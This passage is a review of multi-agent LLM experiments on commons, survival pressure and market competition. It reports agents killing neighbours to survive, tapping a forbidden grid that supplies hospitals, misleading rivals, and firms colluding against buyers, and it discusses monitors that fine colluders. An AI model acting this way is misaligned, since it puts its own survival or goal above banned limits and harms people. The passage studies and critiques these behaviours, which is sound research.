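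In the scarce setting, altruistic groups lasted longer than selfish ones when they ran on the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o). Groups on smaller models collapsed early whichever norm they started with. In the rich setting, groups on smaller models often lasted longer when they started selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit in the rich setting, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups usually lasted about 30 rounds.

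In the rich setting, the choice of model accounted for about 28% of the variation in survival time, and the starting norm for about 2%. In the scarce setting, the norm had no significant effect overall, but its effect differed significantly between models. Instructing agents to be altruistic therefore does not guarantee survival, even in a world built around conservation.

Gupta and colleagues also tested three of the models with parts of the design removed. Groups that could neither learn from others' success nor vote on a rule lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could only vote lasted 27.1 rounds, and among these, the groups that began selfish lasted 38.2. Voting alone sometimes worked better than voting combined with social learning, probably because agents that copy the richest member of a selfish group learn to overfish.

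### Rules that agents write themselves

In Gupta and colleagues' world, agents vote on norms in ordinary language and can ignore them. Agents could also ignore an elected leader's policy in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), because each agent still chose its own catch. The study found that groups which elected a leader's policy had the best welfare and survival, and that they most often elected agents who cared about the group's total reward.

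Rehm removed this freedom in GovSim-SelfGovern, where agents write laws as short Python programs. After each harvest and discussion, an agent may propose a law that caps catches, fines violators, moves savings between members or expels a member. The software tests the law on a copy of the world and returns any errors to the agent that proposed it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

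Each of the five agents needs 7 units a round, or 35 for the group, and can draw on savings if it catches less. Rehm compared three lakes, doing 40 runs on each with lawmaking and 40 without. Each set of 40 consisted of five runs for each of the eight models. A run counted as *intact* survival if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had voted to remove someone.

| Lake | Final capacity | Final safe catch per round | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
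|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Under pressure | 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatally scarce | 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, lawmaking raised intact survival by 22.5 percentage points, a promising but statistically fragile result. Among pairs of runs with matched starting conditions, only the lawmaking group survived intact in 12 and only the lawless group in 3. The probability of a difference this large by chance is 3.5% for a single test, but 21.1% after Rehm's correction for running six such tests. The effect also varied by model. With lawmaking, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no intact runs to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

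The gain disappeared under fatal scarcity. A lake with a capacity of 56 can feed only four agents at 7 units each, so a group without outside savings has to lose a member. Across the three lakes, laws that would immediately remove a named member made up 16.9% of all proposals, but voters passed only 1.6% of these removal laws, compared with 35.4% of laws that capped catches. Of the 118 removal laws proposed under fatal scarcity, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, often including the proposer, although only one had to leave when the lake was full.

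Rehm tried three changes to the fatally scarce lake:

- Letting the models reason at length before they proposed and voted raised intact survival to 27.5%. All 11 successful groups removed members.
- Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury also raised it to 27.5%, but 10 of those 11 groups kept all five agents by sharing out the treasury.
- Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised it to only 15%, which was not a significant improvement.

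The dictators passed fewer laws than the voters did, so that last result may reflect less lawmaking rather than a defect of one-agent rule.

### Arithmetic, foresight and will

A group can deplete its fish stock because its members miscalculate the safe catch, consider only the current round, or understand the danger and still put themselves first. These failures call for different remedies.

Poor calculation probably explains part of the 2024 results. Piatti and colleagues gave each model 150 short problems on each of four skills. Accuracy at working out the safe catch accounted for 76–82% of the variation in survival time between models. Accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch with nobody to consult accounted for the most, 92%, and no model chose one more than 30% of the time. But stronger models tend to do better at everything, so these correlations cannot show that better arithmetic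 alone would have kept the fish from running out.

Two later experiments make arithmetic a less convincing explanation. Curvo and colleagues kept GovSim's mathematics but replaced the fish with trash that housemates had to clear away. Llama-2-13B had emptied the lake in the first month even with the safe limit in its prompt, but it lasted 12 months in every trash run, as did most other models. The agents sometimes suggested taking turns with the trash, as people do with chores, but never with the fish. They seem to have borrowed this familiar solution from the trash story, while the fishing story offered none.

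Borah tested the models' skills separately from their play. Models that answered direct questions correctly did not always use that knowledge in the game. All six models in the table above scored at least 92% when choosing between taking the maximum now and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini was right every time it was asked for a sustainable amount to take, but as king it destroyed the pool in the first round.

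Selfishness does not fully explain the kings' behavior either, because a selfish king that planned ahead would hold back until the end. Suppose the three other agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes it all earns 25 points and ends the game. If it takes $15, it earns 5 + 15 = 20 points, the pool returns to $120, and 12 such rounds bring it 240 points. In two surviving runs that Borah shows in detail, one with GPT-4o and one with o3, the kings took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last. GPT-4o-mini's king wrote that it wanted to maximize its payoff and then took nearly everything at once, which is better described as poor foresight.

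*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a similar problem among four agents that share a renewable electricity reserve. It calls their overuse a coordination failure because preserving the reserve would have served each agent's own long-term goal.

Agents may also fail to agree on who takes what. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents played GovSim without communicating. Their total catch was 207 when they tried to predict one another's moves, and 400 when the prompt instead told them to work out from the shared situation how to divide the task. The model was the same in both cases, and nothing had made the agents more generous. But the instruction may have improved foresight as well as coordination, because working out a fair division also draws attention to the resource's limit.

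The clearest evidence about agents' willingness to act on a shortage comes from Rehm's removal votes, where voters could see both the shortage and the remedy. In seven of the eight models, agents who wrote a removal law supported it less often when it turned out to remove them instead of another agent. More reasoning helped these groups, but it may not always help. Jin, one of GovSim's creators, reports in *Testing LLM cooperation in Multi-Agent Simulation* that advanced reasoning can lead agents to exploit others in ways that people typically avoid.

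However, the agents' willingness to make sacrifices depended on the prompt. Rehm put the same removal law to a vote many times, changing only a short note in the prompt. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note about self-interest.

The timing of the removal also mattered. In a second set of votes, a law passed with 8.3% approval when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and with 54.7% when the same removal would happen in a later round and the preview named nobody.

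## Scarcity, survival and the cost of thinking

Agents that share a lake endanger one another by taking too much. Agents can also face individual shortages, when each has its own reserve of food or energy and shuts down or dies once the reserve is empty. Researchers create these shortages in at least three ways: by offering fewer chances to earn, by increasing how much agents must consume to stay alive, or by leaving agents so little that they could survive only on a neighbor's reserve. Papers tend to call all of these "scarcity" or "survival pressure", although they affect cooperation differently.

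### Paying for every token

In most simulations, agents can deliberate at length without penalty. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) deducts energy from its agents for every *token*, the word or part of a word that a language model generates at each step. Five agents, each running on a different small open model, live for up to 30 simulated days. They earn energy by answering multiple-choice exam questions, which the study calls jobs. Each day offers four easy jobs worth 200 units each, four medium ones worth 500 and four hard ones worth 800. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same job split the reward.

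The models generate text at three points each day. Each agent first recommends an action for every agent, including itself. Each then chooses privately whether to attempt a job, donate energy, or do nothing and lose 10 units. Agents that chose a job then see the answer options and try to solve it. The prompt shows each agent its own last ten days, along with the others' energy levels and recent actions. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down, and only a donation can restart it.

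The energy cost of a model's output is

C = k · T · S^α,

where T is the number of tokens, S is the model's size in billions of parameters, k is a constant of 0.015, and α sets how strongly size raises the price. Hansen and colleagues normally used α = 0.5, so the price grows with the square root of the size. If a 4-billion-parameter model writes 4,000 tokens, it pays 0.015 × 4,000 × √4 = 120 units. A 9-billion-parameter model pays 0.015 × 4,000 × √9 = 180 units for the same amount of text. With α = 0, both would pay 60.

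Energy use differed more between models than the rate per token did, because the larger models also wrote more. When agents pursued their own energy, use was lowest among the small models, at 104 to 140 units a day, while the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B used 451. Dividing by the energy charged per token gives about 3,500 to 4,700 tokens a day for those small models and 10,000 for Qwen3.5-9B.

The price per token was meant to make agents reason economically. It determined which agents ran out of energy, but it seems to have had almost no effect on how much they reasoned. In one variant, Hansen and colleagues set α to 0, which halved the price for the small models and cut it by two-thirds for Qwen3.5-9B. The same division then gives 10,200 tokens a day for Qwen3.5-9B, yet none of the five models changed its output by more than about 6%.

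### Own energy or everyone's energy

Hansen and colleagues prompted the agents with one of two goals, "maximize your own energy" or "maximize the TOTAL energy of ALL agents combined". The table gives averages over five runs with each goal. Efficiency is the energy an agent earned from jobs divided by the energy it spent.

| Model | Days active, own goal | Days active, group goal | Efficiency, own goal | Efficiency, group goal | Actions spent donating, group goal |
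|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0% |

Agents that pursued their own energy never donated. When agents had the group goal, the small models repeatedly revived the two large ones, which received 28 and 31 donations over the five runs. No other agent received more than three. Gemma gave so much that it shut down at least once in two of the five runs, which never happened when it pursued its own energy.

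These rescues probably worked against the goal in the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B, which gave nothing away, earned back only 0.36 units for every unit it spent. Energy a donor kept would have counted in full towards the group's total, so the donors would have done more for that total by leaving Qwen3.5-9B switched off. The group also gained little activity, with the five agents' active days adding up to 112 per run under the group goal and 109 under the selfish one. The agents apparently interpreted "maximize the total" as an instruction to keep everyone running.

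The difference between no donations and 29% is weak evidence of the models' own inclinations, because the experimenters changed the agents' goal. Much of the difference may be obedience, as with agents that a prompt describes as agreeable or selfish. Hansen and colleagues ran no version without an assigned goal, so nobody knows how generous these agents would have been by default.

The selfish goal also affected what agents told one another. Agents pursuing their own energy more often recommended the same job to several others while planning to do something else themselves, which would have made the others split a reward. They also sometimes asked for donations, but received none in the standard setting.

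### Changing one rule at a time

Hansen and colleagues then changed one rule at a time and ran each version with both goals. The table shows the total of the five agents' average active days, out of a possible 150.

| Version | Active days, own goal | Active days, group goal | Hard jobs, own goal | Hard jobs, group goal | Gemma's donations, group goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 109 | 112 | 38% | 36% | 29% |
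| No size penalty | 150 | 150 | 38% | 44% | 0% |
| No discussion | 133 | 143 | 20% | 23% | 13% |
| No memory | 117 | 116 | 57% | 58% | 16% |
| Six jobs a day instead of 12 | 106 | 108 | 33% | 39% | 24% |

Without the size penalty, every agent stayed active throughout and none donated, whichever goal the prompt contained. So the group goal produced gifts only when an agent needed rescuing. Qwen3.5-9B's earnings show why that need disappeared. When pursuing its own energy in this version, it solved 56% of its medium jobs and 34% of its hard ones, so an attempt at either earned about 275 units on average, before any splitting. That was more than the 153 units a day it now spent, but less than the 451 it had spent before.

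Removing the discussion also kept agents alive longer, because the recommendations themselves used tokens. With the group goal, Qwen3-8B went from 19 active days to all 30. But the agents attempted far fewer hard jobs and more often chose the same job as someone else. These collisions rose to about 21 per run with either goal, from 12.8 with the own-energy goal and 8.6 with the group goal. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discussion is vital to coordination. However, agents still talked in the version without a size penalty, and they collided 19 to 20 times per run there too. Much of the rise may come from having more agents awake to collide. Hansen and colleagues suggest instead that agents with plenty of energy care less about avoiding collisions.

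Without memory, agents chose many more hard jobs, presumably because they could not see how often they had failed at them. Hansen and colleagues infer that memory helps agents judge risk. Yet average survival time did not fall without memory, although outcomes varied more. Qwen3-8B, which usually shut down before the end, lasted one whole run, while Gemma shut down in one run despite keeping its energy for itself. When Gemma had the group goal, donations still made up 16% of its actions, so its generosity did not depend on remembering what others had done.

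Halving the number of jobs changed little. The three small models still survived every run when they looked after themselves. With the group goal, Nemotron and Qwen3.5-4B became more efficient, at 1.27 and 1.28, perhaps because a shorter list was easier to choose from. But the shortage was mild. Six jobs remained for five agents, so no agent had to go without work for another to earn.

In the last version, an agent could pay 10 units to sabotage one job, making it worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times across all its runs with the selfish goal. Sabotage used up the agent's action for the day, and with it the chance to earn up to 800 units. Agents may therefore have rarely sabotaged jobs because it was a bad trade, rather than out of restraint.

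The study ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely. Both larger models are also Qwen models, so the study cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of how those models were trained to reason. Its most robust finding is that, across versions, donations followed need, rising and falling with the number of shutdowns.

### When staying alive costs more

In psychology, the Yerkes-Dodson law describes an inverted U between stress and performance, with people doing best under moderate pressure. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, looked for the same curve in cooperation. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lived on a 9-by-9 grid called the Survival Arena. They could gather food, move, rest, train, propose trades or attack. Each agent consumed some food every turn, called its *upkeep*, and died when it ran out. The prompt contained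 no advice on strategy.

Eight food sites each regrew three units a turn, 24 in all, at every level of upkeep. Beside the results, the table shows the number of agents this supply could feed indefinitely, which is 24 divided by the upkeep.

| Upkeep | Agents the food could feed | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 12 | 11 | 76 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 12 | 85 | 4 | 60 |
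| 4 | 6 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

The number of trades peaked at 29 when upkeep was 5, compared with 8 to 12 at the lowest and highest upkeep levels. Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation flourishes at the "edge of viability", where agents are in real danger but have time to deal with it.

The peak rests on a single run. Without it, the counts are 11, 12, 12, 16 and 8, which hardly suggest a curve. One chance encounter could account for much of the difference, since two agents that meet early and find a useful exchange may repeat it many times. Both runs at an upkeep of 2 used the same random seed, which fixes chance events such as starting positions. Pasichnyk takes their similar counts as a sign that runs vary little, but they don't show how much a different starting layout would change the count. The second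 of these runs was meant to have an upkeep of 3, but a configuration error set it to 2, so there is no run at 3.

The right-hand side of the curve also depends on how one counts. The game with an upkeep of 7 lasted only 20 turns, but it produced 0.40 trades a turn, twice the rate at an upkeep of 2, even though few agents were left to trade. Trading also made up 9.5% of agents' actions there, the highest share in any run. Total trades fell under extreme pressure because agents died sooner, rather than because they lost interest in cooperating. Attacks fell from about 80 to 19 for the same reason, since they made up roughly a tenth of all actions at both ends of the curve.

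Conditions on the left-hand side were also harsh. At an upkeep of 2, sixteen agents needed 32 units a turn from a supply of 24, and at least twelve of them died. The experiment therefore compares only different degrees of severe pressure. An earlier series included upkeeps of 0 and 1, but it changed the number of resource sites at the same time. That series also tested upkeeps of 8 to 15, where games ended within 12 turns and agents mostly wandered in search of food.

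In another game, Pasichnyk kept the upkeep at 2 and added competition to reproduce. Half of the agents could propose to have offspring, and the other half accepted or refused. No agents attacked, and 12 of the 19 agents that lived during the game survived to the end. Pasichnyk suggests that agents avoid attacking potential mates. The game also used a smaller grid, lasted only 40 turns and let agents send messages, so any of these changes, or chance, could explain the absence of attacks.

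The hypothesis that trade first rises and then falls as upkeep increases remains reasonable, since agents with plenty have little reason to trade and dead agents cannot trade. Testing it would require many runs at each upkeep level, with different starting layouts and a count of trades per living agent.

### Two agents and no food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a more extreme test, in which agents have nothing to gather. The test world is modeled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs compete for sugar on a grid. Agents lose one unit of energy by standing still and two by moving. They can share energy, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but sets no goal.

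In the harshest trials, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps. One that killed its neighbor at once could last about twice as long but would then starve too unless help came from outside. Masumori and Ikegami repeated the trials with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift. Its last column comes from a separate test described below.

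| Model | Attack | Attack, "game" prompt | Share | Share, "game" prompt | Obeyed an order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 100 |
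| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |

In the same hopeless situation, GPT-4o killed other agents and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave to them. Five of the eight models never attacked. One agent apologized to its neighbor before attacking and explained that it needed energy to survive.

The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so even the most striking contrast in the table is uncertain.

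Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign of a genuine survival instinct that fades when the danger is only a game. A simpler reading is that GPT-4o's behavior depends heavily on wording. They also write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

The poison test is a further reason to doubt that a single survival instinct explains the agents' behavior. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure within 20 steps and warned them that the path crossed poison that would soon kill them. Without the poison, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed in all trials. With it, four models obeyed in only a third. If one drive for self-preservation explained both tests, the models that killed to survive should also have refused to cross the poison. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials and crossed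 the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross, yet readily gave away the energy it needed to survive.

These trials included a world with no food but did not test intermediate levels of scarcity. In larger worlds with food, where up to 60 agents lived for 1,000 steps, GPT-4o shared often but still attacked occasionally, so hunger was not the only cause of its violence. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues have since tested intermediate levels. They ran 135 simulations of a similar world with GPT-4o-mini, each starting with 50 agents, and varied the average sugar per cell from 0.5 to 3 units. Agents chose to attack in about 4–5% of decisions when sugar was scarce and 2–3% when it was plentiful.

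This is better evidence that scarcity raises aggression, though the effect is small and comes from one model. Aggression also varied with an agent's wealth relative to its neighbor's, even though the prompt did not reveal how much sugar the neighbor had. In a fight, the agent with more sugar nearly always won and took everything the loser had. Agents with over 100 units more than a neighbor attacked it in 2.6% of opportunities. The rate fell to 0.8% for agents that were slightly poorer than the neighbor, then rose to 1.5% for those that were poorer by more than 100 units.

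Moroni and colleagues also tried to make agents hostile by instruction. They gave each agent a numerical "gene" and wrote in the prompt that the more two agents' genes differ, the more aggressive the agents are towards each other. The difference in genes explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks. So prompts do not always override circumstances, at least when they describe a tendency rather than a goal.

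### Surviving at the expense of others

In the experiments above, an agent could survive only by working, taking from another agent or receiving help. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) gives agents an unlimited source of energy whose use harms people outside the group. Four agents running on the same model try to last 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power a turn. They can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery. They can also tap a city grid for 10 units, but their prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it is forbidden. Agents can give one another power if they meet at a discussion table.

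Mohammadi and Yavari calculate that an agent needs 12.5 units to last the game. In the scarce setting, each agent starts with 10 and the battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each draws exactly 2.5. Each agent starts with 15 units in the medium setting and 30 in the ample setting, and needs nothing more. The table shows the average number of times per run that a group of four used the forbidden grid, over ten runs, for eight of the eleven models.

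| Model | Ample | Medium | Scarce | Agents surviving when scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

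The choice of model affected how often agents used the grid far more than the supply of power did. Scarcity did increase use among the worst offenders. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, used the grid 59% more often when power was scarce than when it was ample. But these models used it about 20 times or more per run even when they had over twice the power they needed, so scarcity amplified the behavior rather than causing it. For most of the other models, scarcity made little difference.

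The prompt probably contributed to the high numbers. It gave each agent the primary goal of surviving by maintaining its personal power, and it included a warning against wasting turns on talk. An agent that keeps adding to an ample reserve may be taking the survival goal too far while ignoring the ban.

Mohammadi and Yavari also report that cooperation was almost absent, because agents hardly ever gave each other power. In the ample and medium settings, nobody needed a gift, so the lack of gifts does not indicate selfishness. In the scarce setting, the cooperative act was to take only 2.5 units from the battery, which a count of gifts does not include. The published totals for Claude 3.5 Haiku's groups in this setting imply that they drained the battery almost completely in every run, yet fewer than two of the four agents survived on average. This is consistent with the first two arrivals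 taking 5 units each. The agents respected the ban that protected people but failed to share the permitted supply, much as groups fail in GovSim.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested whether simulated guilt could restrain two of the worst models. After an agent used the grid, its next prompts said that it felt strong guilt and an impulse to make amends. This offset most of the effect of scarcity, cutting Gemini 2.0 Flash's uses in the scarce setting from 36.0 to 8.2 per run and Qwen's from 31.3 to 6.9. Mohammadi and Yavari argue that simulated guilt works better than stating moral rules in the prompt from the start, but their results on grid use clearly support this only for Qwen. With the rules alone, Qwen still used the grid 20.8 times per run, while Gemini used it 8.5 times. The rules also raised Gemini's gifts from none to 5.5 per run, compared with 2.3 under simulated guilt.

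### From robbery to a single ruler

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people without a government live in a war of all against all, and escape it by submitting to a sovereign. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that tested whether agents under pressure would create order by themselves in the same way. It used nine agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now long out of date.

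Each agent began with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. It could farm, trade, donate or rob. A victim could concede or resist, and if it resisted, the stronger agent was more likely to win. If it conceded, it permanently let the robber take what it wanted, and in return the robber protected it from other robbers.

At first, more than 60% of actions were robberies. As agents submitted to others, robbery declined and farming increased. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, every other agent had submitted to a single one by day 21, after which trade also grew. All four standard runs ended with a single ruler. No agent donated anything in any run.

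The rules and the prompt explain much of this. The prompt described agents as self-centered, ranked glory above survival and instructed any agent with less than one unit of food to rob. Agents could not undo concessions, and subordinates could not refuse their superior's demands, so bonds of submission could only accumulate. The experiment shows that GPT-3.5-turbo could act out Hobbes's story within rules designed around it, but it is weak evidence that scarcity makes agents form governments.

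Food was not scarce in the long run. A day of farming yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land produce 5 units of food on average, enough for five days. The agents robbed mainly because of the desires specified in their prompt, and only occasionally because they were starving.

When agents remembered only one day instead of their last 30 events, they took more than 90 days on average to unite under one ruler because they kept forgetting their defeats. Numerical scores for aggressiveness and greed had little effect on behavior, unlike the agreeableness scores that later strongly affected the behavior of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

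### Why scarcity has no single effect

The studies disagree partly because they use "scarcity" for different levels of supply relative to need. Artificial Leviathan's farmland could produce about five times what its inhabitants ate. The scarce setting in *Survival at Any Cost?* held exactly enough power for everyone, and the Survival Arena's mildest setting supplied three-quarters of what 16 agents needed. The two agents in the Sugarscape-style trials had no supply at all. *Draining the Energy Commons* is more careful, using controls with abundant energy to find the point where demand exceeds the yield.

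A shortage of opportunities has had the weakest effect so far, but the main test of it, the Energy Society, still had a job for everyone. A higher cost of living clearly shortens lives. It can also give agents a reason to help, since donations in the Energy Society disappeared when thinking became cheap, but only agents with a group goal acted on it. It is unknown whether a moderate cost of living also encourages trade. Models have differed most under the threat of death, when some attacked, some shared and others did neither.

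Pressure therefore seems to increase the consequences of whatever an agent is already inclined or instructed to do. When a neighbor is about to shut down, a helpful agent can save it, and a ruthless one can target it more easily. Extreme pressure limits both because it leaves them too little time to act. Similarly, lawmaking helped Rehm's fishing groups mainly when fish were plentiful. None of these experiments varied opportunities, upkeep and the threat of death separately with the same models and a neutral goal. TerraLingua and Emergence World add evidence from more complex worlds. TerraLingua includes a condition with abundant food, and agents in Emergence World can starve.

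## Competition between firms and between groups

Cooperation counts as success in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can be harmful in a market. Agents that share a lake can benefit everyone who depends on it by agreeing on a quota, whereas agents that run competing firms and hold back output together benefit the firms at their customers' expense. Economists call this *collusion*, or *tacit* collusion if the firms never make an explicit agreement.

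### A market with two firms

In *Cournot competition*, named after a nineteenth-century economist, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the total output sets the price. Suppose the price is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total output of two firms, and each unit costs either firm 40 to make. A firm that produces q units while its rival produces r earns

(100 − (q + r)/2 − 40) × q,

which is highest at q = 60 − r/2. If both firms follow this rule, each produces 40 units, and neither can gain by changing its output alone. This is the competitive outcome. If they acted as a single company, they would do best with 60 units in total.

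| Outcome | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 40 and 40 | 60 | 800 and 800 | 1,600 |
| Collusion | 30 and 30 | 70 | 900 and 900 | 900 |
| One firm cheats | 45 and 30 | 62.50 | 1,012.50 and 675 | 1,406 |

Buyers' surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. Collusion raises the firms' total profit by 200 and lowers buyers' surplus by 700. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. By the earlier formula for lasting cooperation, the threat of a permanent return to competition can sustain collusion if the probability of another round is at least (1,012.50 − 900)/(1,012.50 − 800), or about 0.53.

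### Firms that divide the market

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) uses the same price formula for two products, A and B. In the main setting, one firm makes A for 40 and B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs. Both firms run on the same model. They cannot message each other, but they see the last 15 rounds of market data and keep notes for themselves. The agents are instructed to maximize long-run profit and do not know that the game lasts 50 rounds.

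Under competition, each firm would make about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products would sell for 63.33, and each firm would earn 1,444 a round. If each firm made only the product that is cheaper for it to make, it could produce 60 units, charge 70 and earn 1,800. In a run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely in this way, and buyers' surplus fell to about 73% of its competitive level. Full monopoly would have reduced it to 67%.

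Lin and colleagues measure market division and harm to buyers separately. Many of the six models they tested divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers. Specialization can even help buyers, because each firm makes the product it can make more cheaply. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier runs with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, firms often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That puts 85 units of each product on the market at a price of 57.50, below the competitive price.

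The firms never returned to a market they had left. Lin and colleagues conclude that the firms understood the danger of retaliation, and some of the agents' notes do mention it, but the firms also had little to gain by returning. A firm that entered its rival's monopoly would do best by producing 20 units, which would add only 200 to its profit of 1,800. The prompt also suggested that making very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified when its costs were high. Nobody told the firms to collude, but this hint encouraged them to specialize.

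*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) added a second decision, how much to invest in lowering production costs. Prices sometimes reached twice the competitive level. The agents made near-optimal choices against programmed opponents, which Deshpande and Jacobson take as evidence that the high prices did not come from incompetence. In markets with several firms, mid-sized and large firms held back output, while small ones produced roughly the competitive amount or more. Prices returned to the competitive level when the experimenters replaced the few largest firms with programs that always chose the most profitable response to the latest market data.

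### Is anyone punishing the cheats?

High prices alone do not show that firms are enforcing a cartel. They could also come from a fixed habit, such as always charging twice the cost. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement by copying a running market and forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period. For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced to charge 1.63, a rival that punishes price cuts will lower its own price in the next period.

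Of nine models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a firm maximizing only its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Even so, GPT-5.2's firms reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Most of the other models' high prices seemed to come from how those models handle numbers. When Tran and Yu expressed all prices in a currency unit ten times smaller, which should make no difference to a strategic firm, the agents' prices usually moved to a different point between the competitive and monopoly levels.

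The agents' behavior also did not reliably match what they wrote. Models other than GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

Tran and Yu also trained small models against programmed rivals. An agent trained against a tit-for-tat rival learned to keep prices high but did not learn to punish price cuts. One trained against a rival that often cheated learned to match price cuts. When each was paired with a copy of itself, both charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. A 10% price cut was profitable against the first agent, but against the second it lost money in four of nine training runs.

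The difference matters for policy because a regulator who wants to break up a cartel needs to know whether anything sustains it. No one has tested the market division reported by Lin and colleagues or the high prices reported by Deshpande and Jacobson in this way. Tran and Yu studied a different game and mostly small models, so their results cast doubt on these interpretations but don't refute them.

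### A written ban and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested two ways to stop market division in Lin and colleagues' two-product market. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. Some firms had no rules, others had a written ban on collusion and market division in their prompts, and a third group faced a monitoring program that checked the market for signs of division, issued warnings, and fined or suspended firms that continued. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and firms could earn credits by returning to competition.

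In theory, such a system deters collusion if pS ≥ G, where p is the probability of a penalty, S is its size and G is the gain from colluding. A firm earns up to 356 more per round by dividing this market than by competing. The lowest fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which deters division if the firm expects to pay it at least 56% of the time. With the highest fine, that threshold falls to 20%.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). Each condition had 90 runs.

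| Condition | Average grade | Runs graded severe | Firms' total profit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini's average grade even rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the grade in all six pairings, through frequent penalties rather than the threat of them. There were 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs.

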